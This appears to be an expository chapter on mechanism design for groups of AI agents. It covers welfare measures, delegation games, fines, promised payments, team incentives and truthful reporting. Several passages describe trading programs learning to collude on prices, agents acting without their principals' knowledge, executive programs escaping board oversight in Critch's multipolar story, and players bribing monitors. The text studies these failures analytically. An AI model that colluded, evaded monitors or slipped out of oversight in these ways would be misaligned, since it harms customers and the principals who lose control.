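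The designer also has to decide whose rewards to count. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes situations in which people want agents to cooperate from those, such as markets, in which they want them to compete. Suppose two selling programs earn 2 each at competitive prices, while buyers gain 10. If the programs learn to keep prices high, they earn 5 each and buyers gain 1. The sellers' joint reward rises from 4 to 10, but the total for everyone falls from 14 to 11. A designer who counted only the programs' rewards would judge this collusion a success.

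The sum usually leaves out the designer's own transfers. This stops a designer from claiming an improvement just by handing out money, but it also hides what the intervention costs, so the designer should report that cost separately.

### The share of the gap closed

A welfare score on its own says little about a design. A joint reward of 5.5 would be an excellent result in the Prisoner's Dilemma of the earlier table and an unremarkable one in Chicken, where simple learners reach 5.44 unaided. The share of the gap closed puts a result in proportion:

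$$\text{share} = \frac{W_{\text{design}} - W_{\text{baseline}}}{W_{\text{best}} - W_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $W_{\text{design}}$ is welfare with the designer's rules, $W_{\text{baseline}}$ is welfare without them, and $W_{\text{best}}$ is the highest welfare the agents' behaviour could produce. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare is 2 without the rules and at most 6, so rules that raise it to 5 close three-quarters of the gap. The share is 0 if the rules made no difference and negative if they lowered welfare.

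Without the baseline, the designer gets credit for whatever the agents would have done anyway. We also need the best attainable figure to judge how much of the possible improvement a gain achieves. An extra 0.36 closes 64% of the gap between the two figures in Chicken, but only 9% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The best attainable figure is easy to read from a payoff table, but in a game like Gathering, researchers usually have to estimate it, for instance by training all the agents on the group's total reward and taking the best result. Apart from chance variation between runs, any error in this estimate makes it too low, so designs look better than they are. If the baseline is 20 and a design reaches 65, it appears to close 75% of the gap when the best is estimated at 80, but it closes only 56% if the true best is 100.

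The share also depends on the welfare measure. Suppose that a clumsy rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes one player cooperate while the other keeps defecting, for rewards of 0 and 4. If welfare is the sum of the rewards, it has risen from 2 to 4 and the rule has closed half the gap. If welfare is the minimum reward, it has fallen from 1 to 0 when the best was 3, so the share is −50%. Anyone who picks the measure after seeing the results can report the more flattering figure.

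### Agents that act for different principals

In a marketplace, the trading programs' rewards only stand in for what the customers want. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this with separate payoffs for the agents, who act, and their principals, who live with the results.

In their example, two driverless cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car alone on its road gets 6 for the motorway or 2 for the beachfront. If both cars take the same road, each gets 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took different roads, one would get 6 and the other 2, and by taking turns they could each average 4.

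A control failure occurs when a car takes the motorway although its passenger would have preferred the beach. A cooperation failure occurs when both cars do as their passengers wish and jam the motorway. Either can come from the wrong preferences or from a lack of ability, so Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running up to 1:

- *Individual alignment* compares the agent's preferences with its principal's, after putting both on a standard scale. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposed. With the distance used in the experiments it works out as $1 - \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of payoffs across outcomes. Unrelated preferences therefore score about 0.29.
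- *Individual capability* is how much of the available reward an agent gets, given what the others do. If its worst reply would earn 2 and its best 10, an agent that earns 8 scores 0.75.
- *Collective alignment* compares each agent with an imaginary one whose only aim is the group's welfare, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences.
- *Collective capability* is how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best attainable welfare. For agents that make no individual mistakes, it is the share of the gap closed with the worst equilibrium as the baseline.

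Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control over each agent does not guarantee good collective outcomes. In some two-player games, both agents share their principals' preferences exactly and play without error, yet the only equilibrium wastes almost all the welfare at stake. They construct other games where this happens even though the two agents have almost identical preferences.

If the agents are fully capable, alone and together, and perfectly aligned with their principals, the principals reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, but it may fall short of their highest total because the agents' rewards can be on different scales. For example, suppose two principals value two outcomes at (9, 1) and (4, 4), and the second agent's rewards are multiplied by 10. Both agents still rank the outcomes as their principals do, but the agents' total is now 19 for the first outcome and 44 for the second.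 Cooperative agents therefore choose the second, which gives the principals a total of 8 when 10 was possible. This is the exchange-rate problem again, now between the agents' rewards. Sourbut and colleagues describe solving all four problems as generally necessary and sufficient for good outcomes, but their proof shows that the highest total also requires each agent's rewards to be on the same scale relative to its principal's.

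When the scales do match, the principals' average loss has an upper limit:

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m^i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}^i) \;+\; r\,\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)\big]$$

The left side is the gap between the best average welfare the $n$ principals could have had, $\hat w_\star$, and what they got, $\hat w$. The sum on the right is the loss from misaligned agents, where $\mathrm{IA}^i$ is individual alignment, $\hat m^i$ is the strength of principal $i$'s preferences and $K$ is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. In the square brackets, $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ is the loss from individual mistakes, and the last term is the loss from failing to cooperate. Here $\mathrm{CC}$ is collective capability, $w_0$ is the agents' welfare in their worst equilibrium and $w_\star$ is their best welfare. The factor $r$ converts agents'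 units into principals' units. Collective alignment does not appear because it governs the distance between the best attainable welfare and the ideal in which everybody gets a favourite outcome at once. For the two cars, the best attainable welfare is 4 and the ideal is 6.

In some games, arbitrarily small individual mistakes lower welfare from the ideal almost to the worst possible level.

To check the theory, the researchers generated random games with about ten outcomes each, held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. The researchers think alignment mattered more than capability because coordinating is easy in such small games. Collective alignment also set an upper limit on the principals' welfare when conditions were otherwise ideal. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the limits on the loss were looser.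 Alignment was much easier than capability to estimate from observed play. To estimate capability, an observer would need to compare the agents' results with better outcomes, which agents of fixed ability may never reach. Watching agents only together also doesn't show how well each would do alone. The proofs are the stronger part of this work, because random games give little evidence of how often real markets resemble the bad cases.

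The model gives each agent one principal. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reviews models in which several principals pay the same agent. When their interests are close, they share the agent's costs, and each does at least as well as it would by controlling the agent alone. When their interests are nearly opposed, they bid against one another until one of them pays the whole cost and overpays the agent. Sharing works only if each principal's income from the joint action is at least the profit it could make alone, and their total profit from the action is at least the sum of those profits. For example, suppose two principals could make profits of 3 and 4 alone, and a joint action would bring them incomes of 6 and 5. If the action costs 3, they can share, because their total profit is 8 and they would make 7 separately. If it costs 5, their total profit is only 6, so they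 cannot.

An external designer can be in this agent's position. The operator of a marketplace, for example, answers to its owners and depends on both sellers and buyers. If the interests of these groups diverge far enough, whoever pays the operator most decides what the rules are meant to achieve.

### A state of nature among the principals

Even if agents obey their principals perfectly, the principals may have no common authority above them. In *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke answers readers who doubt that anyone was ever in a state of nature by saying that the rulers of independent governments are in one with each other. He adds that leagues and bargains between them don't end it, because only an agreement to form one political community does. Customers of one marketplace usually have courts above them, but governments that deploy agents against each other don't, and companies in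 different countries may have no court that can enforce a judgment against both.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists bad-faith bargaining, tacit collusion and the tragedy of the commons among the failures to expect when agents act for principals with divergent interests. All three are familiar from human markets, but with software agents a principal may not have asked for the behaviour or even know about it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) traces failures of this kind to the cumulative effect of many actions on something shared, so an inspector who examined one action at a time might find nothing wrong.

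The evidence that well-behaved agents produce these results is weaker than the claim suggests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned collectives, but concedes that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Sourbut and colleagues fill this gap in theory with games in which the agents are perfectly aligned by construction.

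*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the most far-reaching version of the argument. "Multipolar" means having many centres of power. In its main story, companies adopt software that manages staff and makes business decisions. Firms that are slow to automate fall behind, and the automated firms increasingly trade with each other. Boards can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely placate them, and regulators cannot follow the transactions. Production eventually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

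Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate and keep up. Countries that regulate strictly lose business to those that do not. The ending is the same each time, and he concludes that competitive pressure to produce causes it, regardless of who takes which step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person rejoins them, so redirecting the whole group can be easier than redirecting a single member. Two possible remedies are giving every agent a strong preference against harming humanity and reducing the competitive pressure, and he thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

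Critics reply that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary way. A chief executive program that served its shareholders would tell the board what was happening, and would work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories. Competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but not why none of the proceeds reach people, especially since keeping people alive would cost a rich automated economy very little. Some critics add that well-aligned systems could themselves work out how to cooperate, so solving control would solve most of the cooperation problem.

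Defenders answer that alignment comes in degrees and that competition weakens it. Regular meetings between the program and the board keep the company doing what the board wants, but slow it down. A board that fears being overtaken tells the program to stop consulting it, although every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings. The company then gradually departs from what its board wants as small errors accumulate. If each decision independently has a 99.99% chance of being what the board would want, the chance that 10,000 in a row are all right is about 37%.

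In this version the players are the boards. If each board does better by dropping its meetings whatever the others do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and making the programs more obedient does not change the payoffs. If each board would keep its meetings as long as the others did, they are in a Stag Hunt, and a trustworthy way to show that the meetings still take place could be enough to preserve them. The critics are right that the story leaves out where the proceeds go, and extinction does not follow without that step. But the boards' dilemma is enough to support the more modest conclusion that principals can all lose through obedient agents.

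*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that putting one well-aligned system in charge would create a single point of failure, even though it would remove the problem of coordinating several systems. If the system's alignment is subtly wrong, or if conditions move outside its training, no rival or independent check can correct it. Users and regulators also can't be relied on to weed out uncooperative systems, because selection favours cooperation only under conditions that AI deployment often violates. The worry about a single point of failure also applies to a single designer above all the principals. Such a designer would end the state of nature among them, but they would then depend on its having the right goal.

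### What holds the designer to the goal

Suppose a platform takes 10% of sales and can choose between two sets of rules. The first produces sales of 100 and a user surplus of 20, where surplus is the value users get beyond what they pay. The second produces sales of 60 and a surplus of 50. The platform earns 10 under the first set and 6 under the second, so it prefers the rules that leave its users 30 worse off. A planner trained to raise the platform's revenue would make the same choice, and would do so more reliably as it learned better. An outside party could reverse the preference by paying the platform a bonus of more than about 13% of user surplus, but the platform has no reason to create that incentive for itself.

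Hobbes leaves his designer, the sovereign, unbound by the covenant. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he explains that subjects make the covenant with one another and that the sovereign makes none with them. The sovereign therefore cannot break it, and no subject can refuse to obey on the grounds that it has been broken by the sovereign. If the sovereign had made a promise, somebody would have to judge whether it had kept it, and with no judge above both sides, the dispute would again be settled by force.

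Locke argues that absolute rule repeats the problem people leave the state of nature to escape, which is that they judge their own cases. "Absolute monarchs are but men", and an absolute prince judges his own case with an army behind him. Locke concludes that the prince and his subjects are still in the state of nature, since they have no common judge, and that the subjects are worse off than before because they have lost the freedom to defend their rights themselves. How far this applies to a platform depends on whether its users can leave. A seller who can move to a rival marketplace keeps some of that freedom, but one whose customers and trading record are all on one platform, and who can appeal only to that platform, is closer to the position of the prince's subjects.

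An independent judge answers Locke's complaint only if the judge is honest. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) addresses a gap in mechanism design, the theory he won the prize for founding. He argues that an equilibrium enforces itself only among the strategies the designer has listed, which he calls legal. Economists often call an equilibrium self-enforcing because no player gains by changing strategy alone, but players can also cheat. The "true game" includes everything they are able to do, and in his terms enforcement succeeds when illegal strategies in that game are less attractive than legal ones.

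The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this can matter. With a fine of 2 on every defection, a player facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, and cooperating is also better against a defector. Suppose players can instead avoid the fine by giving the monitor a bribe of 0.5. Defecting then earns 3.5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 against another briber, where cooperating would earn nothing. Both players defect and bribe the monitor, and each ends up with 0.5, half of what it would have earned without a designer.

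Bribery is no longer worthwhile once the necessary bribe exceeds 1. If the monitor values its job at 5 and has a one-in-four chance of losing it for taking a bribe, it will refuse any bribe below 1.25, and the fine works again. But someone has to inspect the monitor, and someone else has to inspect that inspector, so the chain of inspectors appears to be endless.

Hurwicz offers several ways to end the regress of guards who need guarding. Some rules need no guard because a device enforces them, such as one in a car park that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Removing the beam from Gathering also needs no guard. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, are honest and have the power to make others behave. Voters can dismiss the supervisors of corrupt officials, which puts the people whom the guards protect at the top of the chain of supervision. Guards can also watch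 each other in a circle. Ambition can motivate enforcement too, as in his example of officials who wanted promotion and set up a sting against an agency whose members passed a share of their bribes up to their supervisors.

These examples show that the chain can end, but Hurwicz calls his evidence "casual empiricism", and he cites Prohibition as a law that nobody managed to enforce. The circle of guards is the least convincing example. He assumes that each guard keeps the next one honest by watching him, but three guards who watch only each other could also agree to split the treasure.

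Binmore reaches a similar conclusion from the other direction. In his view, a social contract is a shared understanding about which equilibrium to play. Only equilibria can last, he argues, because there is no enforcer outside society, and even police officers and judges are players. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) gives the example of drivers who obey the speed limit for fear of the traffic police, who in turn enforce it for fear of being punished themselves. Binmore worries less about bribes than about bureaucracies gradually coming to serve their own staff, which he expects wherever officials' duties conflict with their incentives.

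He relies on the folk theorem, a result about games that the same players repeat indefinitely. If the players are patient enough and can monitor each other easily, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest average payoff the others could force on that player, because they can punish anyone who departs from it. For example, Antwerp's diamond traders hand stones to each other for inspection without contracts, and a trader suspected of cheating loses access to the market.

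Binmore calls equilibria self-policing and Hurwicz denies that they enforce themselves, but they are talking about different games. Hurwicz means an equilibrium of the legal game, which players can leave by breaking the law. Binmore means an equilibrium of what he calls the game of life, whose rules nobody can break because they already cover every possible action, including crime. Both positions lead to the same test, which is to list everything the agents, the monitors and the designer could actually do and check that none of them gains by departing from the plan.

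Binmore's account explains how a group selects among equilibria, so it is little help when none of the available equilibria is good for the group. Somebody then has to change the game, and they need a reason to change it for the group's benefit. The folk theorem doesn't guarantee a good result either, because mutual punishment can sustain a bad arrangement as well as a good one. For example, a ruler may honor its promises to the supporters who keep it in power and neglect everybody else, and a platform may do the same with its largest sellers.

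Users can hold the platform to the goal if they can punish it. Suppose they discover after one period how little they gain under the high-sales rules, and sales then fall permanently from 100 to 50. If the platform gives each period 90% of the weight of the one before, those rules earn it $10 + 45 = 55$ in total, against $6/(1 - 0.9) = 60$ under the rules that are better for users. A self-interested platform would then choose the better rules, but only because sales fall below about 56. They will not fall that far if users cannot see what they are losing, or if every other marketplace has the same rules.

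## Setting payments and penalties

The most direct payment scheme is the one that Baumann and colleagues mention for a designer with unlimited funds, which pays each agent the sum of the others' rewards on top of its own. Each agent's total is then

$$r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j = W$$

where $W$ is the welfare of the whole group, so every agent wants the group's best outcome. The bill is enormous, however. If ten agents earn 3 each, welfare is 30 and each agent is due another 27, so the designer pays out 270. With $n$ agents, it pays $n-1$ times the welfare it secures.

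Players may also fail to reach the best outcome even when they all want it. In the Stag Hunt from the earlier table, this rule gives each player 6 if both cooperate and 2 otherwise. A player that expects the other to defect gets 2 whatever it does, so it has no reason to switch to cooperating, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

The designer can recover the money through a fixed fee. If each of the ten agents pays 27 to take part, the fees and payments cancel when the group achieves the highest welfare it can. The fee doesn't change the agents' incentives, because it stays the same whatever they do. But the designer has to know that highest welfare in advance. If it expects 40 and charges each agent 36, but the group achieves only 30, each agent ends up with −6 and would have been better off not taking part.

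### Fines, bonuses and deposits

A designer can usually spend less by paying only for the difference between an agent's choices. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, so a fine above 1 on every defection makes cooperation dominant (the best choice whatever the other player does). If the fine works, nobody defects and the designer never collects it. A bonus for cooperating must also exceed 1, but the designer pays it to both players in every round, for a total of more than 2 per round on a joint reward of 6.

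Bonuses can still be the cheaper way to begin. Baumann and colleagues count both fines and bonuses as costs, and note that rewarding cooperation costs less than punishing defection if and only if cooperation is the less common action. With a fine or bonus of 1.1 and agents that cooperate 10% of the time, bonuses average 0.11 per agent per round and fines average 0.99. At 90% cooperation the figures are reversed, so a designer could start with bonuses and switch to fines as cooperation spreads. A fine can backfire on people by changing how they see the offence, whereas a learning program only subtracts it from its reward.

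A designer that cannot impose fines may be able to require a deposit instead. A marketplace operator could take 1.1 from every trader at the start of a round and return it to those that cooperate. A trader that defects then loses 1.1, as it would under a fine. Traders have a reason to accept the deposit because they expect to earn 3 with it and 1 without it.

If the designer can see who defected, it can also pass the money to the other player. Suppose a defector pays $x$ to a cooperator, and no money moves when both players do the same thing. Defecting against a cooperator now earns $4 - x$ instead of 4, and cooperating against a defector earns $x$ instead of 0. Any $x$ above 1 removes greed and fear. The designer neither gains nor loses money, even when an agent defects by mistake.

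If the best outcome still includes some of the behaviour a fine penalises, the fine will be collected. A road toll is an example. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a network with two routes. One always takes an hour, say, and the other takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the traffic uses it. Selfish drivers all choose the second route because it is never slower, so every journey takes an hour. A toll of $x$ on that route, equal to the delay a driver imposes on the rest, sends half the traffic each way and cuts the average journey to three-quarters of an hour. Yet no driver is better off, because those on the slower route still take an hour and those on the faster route save half an hour but pay a toll worth half an hour. The entire gain goes into toll revenue, and drivers benefit only if the designer returns it to them.

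### Promises the designer never has to keep

In the Stag Hunt, fear is the only obstacle to cooperation, and the designer can remove it by promising to pay any lone cooperator more than 1. Both players then cooperate, so the designer never has to make that payment and doesn't need fines or regular bonuses.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, which first appeared in 2004, turn this trick into a general theory. Their designer cannot change the rules, forbid actions or take money from anyone. It can only promise payments for outcomes that it observes, and the players believe it. It assumes very little about them in return, namely that they avoid dominated strategies (those that some alternative never falls short of and sometimes beats). A set of promises *k-implements* an outcome if it leaves the players with no other undominated choices and costs the designer at most $k$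 when they make them. In a game with finitely many strategies, the lowest price of a target outcome $z$ is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\,\big[\,U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)\,\big]$$

where $U_i(z)$ is player $i$'s payoff at the target and $U_i(x_i, z_{-i})$ is its payoff if it alone switches to $x_i$. The price is thus the sum of what each player could gain by leaving the target on its own. No term is negative, because a player can always stay. It follows that a target costs nothing exactly when it is an equilibrium already.

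The designer actually pays the money it promises at the target, so that payment has to match what an agent could gain by deviating. Everywhere else, the designer can promise whatever makes the target strategy best, because it pays those amounts only if someone deviates. The table applies the formula to the three earlier games.

| Game and target | Promise | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate | 1 for cooperating with a cooperator, more than 1 for cooperating with a defector | 2 |
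| Stag Hunt, both cooperate | More than 1 to a lone cooperator | 0 |
| Chicken, both cooperate | 0.5 for cooperating with a cooperator | 1 |
| Chicken, player 1 gives way | More than 0.5 to player 1 if both cooperate, more than 1 to player 2 if both defect | 0 |

In Chicken, the designer can get a joint reward of 5.5 without paying anything, with one player receiving 2 and the other 3.5. By paying 1 per round, it can get both players to cooperate and receive 3 each. Whether this is worth paying for depends on the welfare measure, since the joint reward rises by 0.5 and the minimum reward by 1.

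In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, such as two communication lines. An agent alone on the fast line gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow line gets 4. If they share a line, each gets half of what a lone user would get. The designer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast line, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast line is then the dominant choice for agent 1, and the slow line is dominant for agent 2. They choose different lines and earn a total of 10, and the designer pays nothing.

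Those promises are larger than necessary, which is a risk if the agents can make side deals. If both chose the fast line, they would earn 3 each and collect another 10 from the designer, giving them 16 to split, compared with 10 if they follow the plan. Agent 1 needs a promise of only just over 1, and agent 2 needs just over 4. With promises of that size, sharing a line would yield about 7 or 8 in total, including the promised payment, so the agents would do better by following the plan.

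Calling the promise free also assumes that no player makes a mistake. If each Stag Hunt player defects by accident 5% of the time, one of them cooperates alone in 9.5% of rounds, and a promise of 1.1 costs about 0.10 per round. Even if the designer never pays, it needs the money in reserve, because an agent that doubts the promise will act as if it were still playing the original game. Trial-and-error learners respond to a promise, as to a fine, only after triggering it, so the theorem does not guarantee that they reach the target. Monderer and Tennenholtz also prove that when the designer would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large games.

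### Fining the wrong agent

All of this assumes that the designer can tell who did what. Rauh (2018) compares a pin factory with a restaurant. If the pins come out blunt and the work is clearly divided, the employer presumably knows whose fault it is, but when a restaurant disappoints, it may be hard to tell whether the food was to blame. When monitoring is imperfect, agents that merely had bad luck are also punished.

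Suppose that the designer fines a defector with probability $d$ and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability $f$. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma still gains 1, and it raises the chance of a fine by $d - f$, so cooperation is the better choice only if

$$(d - f) \times \text{fine} > 1$$

A monitor that catches 90% of defectors and wrongly fines 10% of cooperators needs a fine above 1.25 to deter defection. If it catches 50% and wrongly fines 20%, it needs a fine above 3.33. Baumann and colleagues capped their payments at 3, and under that cap the detection rate $d$ must exceed the wrongful-fine rate $f$ by more than one third. A high detection rate alone is not enough, because a monitor that fines everybody catches every defector without deterring defection.

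Better evidence lets the designer set a smaller fine. If a detector flags 60% of defectors and 40% of cooperators, for example, the fine has to exceed 5. If the designer runs five checks and fines only when at least three of them point to defection, the rates become about 68% and 32%, and a fine of 2.75 is enough. This works only if the checks' errors are independent, because five copies of one flawed detector would make the same mistakes.

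Wrongful fines also reduce what cooperators earn. With error rates of 90% and 10% and a fine of 1.3, a cooperator loses an average of 0.13 per round. Bad enough monitoring would leave a cooperator with less than the 1 it would earn if everyone defected and there were no designer, but only if fines exceed 3. Capping fines at 3 therefore has a second use, because any scheme that works under the cap leaves cooperators better off than no scheme.

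Passing each fine to the other player keeps the money in the group, so two cooperators who are fined equally often lose nothing on average. However, each player then profits when the other is found guilty. This is dangerous if the players supply the evidence, because they would have a reason to invent offences, but harmless if the evidence comes from the designer's own logs.

### Paying a team for its joint output

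Sometimes the designer sees only a group's total output. Suppose four agents produce output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of $a$ costs an agent $a^2/2$. Welfare is output minus the total cost of effort. Each unit of effort adds 1 to output, so welfare is highest when each agent works until its marginal cost is 1, which happens at an effort of 1. Output is then 4, effort costs 2 in total, and welfare is 2. If the agents share output equally, each receives only a quarter of what it adds and stops at an effort of 0.25. Output falls to 1 and welfare to 0.875.

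Under equal sharing, $n$ agents of this kind reach $2/n - 1/n^2$ of the best attainable welfare, which is 75% for two agents, 44% for four and 19% for ten. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams have an advantage, without needing to derive the optimal contract, and report that American survey data on workers fit this finding.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no cleverer division of the output can solve the problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the details of the proof, which assumes that output and the costs of effort change smoothly, that agents care about money minus effort, and that the sharing rule depends on output alone and hands all of it out. Suppose that everyone is working at the ideal level and one agent eases off until output drops by a small amount $\varepsilon$. At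 the ideal level, the last bit of effort costs as much as it produces, so the agent saves about $\varepsilon$. Deterring the agent requires cutting its pay by at least that much. But the designer cannot tell who eased off, so the pay of all four agents must fall by at least $\varepsilon$, or $4\varepsilon$ in total. Total pay can fall by only $\varepsilon$, because the rule hands out all the output.

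The designer can solve this problem by not always handing out all of the output. It could pay each agent 1 if output reaches 4 and nothing if it falls short. An agent that eases off then saves at most 0.5 and loses 1. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal, who can run incentive schemes that don't balance the budget. He also saw it as a reason why firms with partly separate owners have an advantage over partnerships.

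The all-or-nothing scheme has weaknesses of its own. If an agent expects the other three to do nothing, it would have to supply an effort of 4 at a cost of 8 to earn 1, so it is also an equilibrium for nobody to work. The scheme replaces the free-riding problem with one of confidence in the other agents, much like a Stag Hunt. Worse, whoever keeps the forfeited output profits from failure. An owner could secretly pay one agent 1.5 to do nothing. Output would be 3, the other three would get no pay, and the owner would keep 1.5 instead of nothing.

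A gentler scheme pays every agent the entire output minus a fixed 3. This is the opening rule of paying everyone for the whole group's results, with the fee included. Each agent keeps the full value of its own effort, so an effort of 1 is best whatever the others do, and the idle equilibrium disappears. But the owner is still tempted, because if one agent idles, everyone's pay falls to zero and the owner keeps 3.

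Holmstrom's remedy also depends on agents that are indifferent to risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that it doesn't generally work for agents that dislike risk, but that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low, can. If the remaining agent is chosen at random and collects what the others lose, the budget balances and the gamble itself punishes agents that dislike risk. A program trained to maximise its average reward has no aversion to such a gamble, so the contract wouldn't change its behaviour.

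*Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* fits a model of this kind to the payroll records of a copper mine that paid production bonuses to teams. It estimates that incentive problems and free-riding within teams accounted for two-thirds of the profit lost relative to a mine with full information, and that the simple form of the bonus accounted for the rest. Both estimates depend on the model's assumptions about the miners.

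### Asking agents what they know

A designer who sees every action may still lack the information needed to tell which action is right. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player privately learns which of two situations it is in. The designer wants it to choose U in one situation, where D could earn it 7 more, and D in the other, where U could earn it 1 more. Because the designer sees the choice but not the situation, it must offer the same payments in both. The payment for U would have to be at least 7 more than the payment for D and also at least 1 less, which is impossible on any budget.

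A designer who needs agents' private information can ask them for it. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' actions or reports into outcomes and payments, and designers can use the revelation principle to work out how much a mechanism can achieve. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written to explain that year's economics prize, presents the principle this way: if agents reach an outcome in equilibrium under some set of rules, the designer can also reach it by asking for their private information under rules that make honesty an equilibrium.

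A sealed-bid auction shows why. Suppose there are two bidders, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. The designer can instead ask the bidders for their values and bid half of each value on their behalf. If a bidder could gain by misreporting its value, it could also have gained by changing its bid in the original auction, so the original bids would not have been an equilibrium.

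The revelation principle is most useful for proving that an outcome can't be achieved, because if no mechanism with honest reporting as an equilibrium achieves it, no mechanism does. It doesn't guarantee that this equilibrium is the only one, or that learning agents will find it.

Groves payments make honest reporting each agent's best choice, whatever the others report. Suppose three agents value a bridge at 5, 4 and 3, and building it costs 9. Each reports a value, and the designer builds the bridge if the reports add up to more than the cost. Each agent then pays the cost minus what the other two reported. If all three report honestly, the charges are 2, 1 and 0. An agent's report affects whether the bridge is built but not its own charge. The agent wants the bridge exactly when its value exceeds that charge, which is also when the bridge is worth building, so it gains nothing by lying.

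The charges raise only 3 towards a bridge that costs 9. The shortfall arises for the same reason as under the opening rule. The bridge is worth only 3 more than it costs, but each of the three agents ends up with a net gain of 3, so the designer has to provide the other $(3-1) \times 3 = 6$.

A different version charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. Garrido-Merchán's example is an auction of two items. One bidder values item A at 6, a second values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but has no use for a single item. The first two bidders win because their combined value is 11, which is more than 9. Without the first bidder, the others would have got 9, and with it they get 5, so it pays 4. The second bidder likewise pays 3. Garrido-Merchán points out that reinforcement learning uses the same formula and calls it the difference reward, which is the team's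 result minus the result with the agent absent or doing some default action. In both cases, the subtracted part doesn't depend on what the agent does, so it cannot distort the agent's choice.

This time the designer has 7 left over and cannot simply hand it back. If the three bidders shared it equally, the losing bidder could gain by claiming to value the pair at 10.9. It would still lose, but the winners' charges would rise to 5.9 and 4.9, and its share of the revenue would grow from 2.33 to 3.60. The Academy explains that sharing a surplus destroys the incentive to be truthful, while throwing it away is inefficient.

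The budget can balance if the designer requires only that honesty be each agent's best policy on average, given what it expects the others to report. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found such a mechanism in 1979, but participation must be compulsory, because some agents that know their own values would rather not take part. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that if participation is voluntary and everyone must consent, the chance of funding a shared project tends to zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests this may help explain why French villages, which required unanimity, drained marshes and enclosed fields much later than English ones.

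### One buyer and one seller

Voluntary participation causes trouble even when two agents want to trade a single object. Suppose the object is worth $w$ to the seller and $v$ to the buyer, and each knows only its own value. Under a Groves scheme, whenever $v$ is higher, the buyer would pay $w$ and the seller would receive $v$. Neither can affect its own price by lying, so both are honest and every worthwhile trade takes place. But the designer must supply the difference, $v - w$, which is the whole gain from the trade. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the designer must add 1/6 on average.

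*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that, without outside money, no rules can make a buyer and a seller trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. The theorem assumes that both traders are risk-neutral, that their values are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges, and that each may refuse to take part once it knows its own value. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest sufficient subsidy is 1/6, which is also the average gain from such trade. The designer cannot recover the subsidy through a fixed fee, because a seller whose value is close to 1 expects to gain almost nothing and would refuse to take part rather than pay.

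The best rule without a subsidy lets the object change hands only if the buyer values it at least 0.25 more than the seller does. This captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. A double auction can achieve this result if both traders name a price and, when the buyer's is higher, trade halfway between the two. In the equilibrium that does so, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. The same auction has infinitely many other equilibria, and in some of them all the gains are lost.

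The impossibility result depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, each with equal probability, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite give this example, and add that even the smallest continuous spread of values over the whole range would bring the impossibility back. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is possible in some natural examples if the value a trader places on money depends on whether it has the object. This exception doesn't apply to agents like those of Baumann and colleagues, whose payments simply add to their rewards. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) extends the problem to deals that cover several assets at once, such as patent portfolios.

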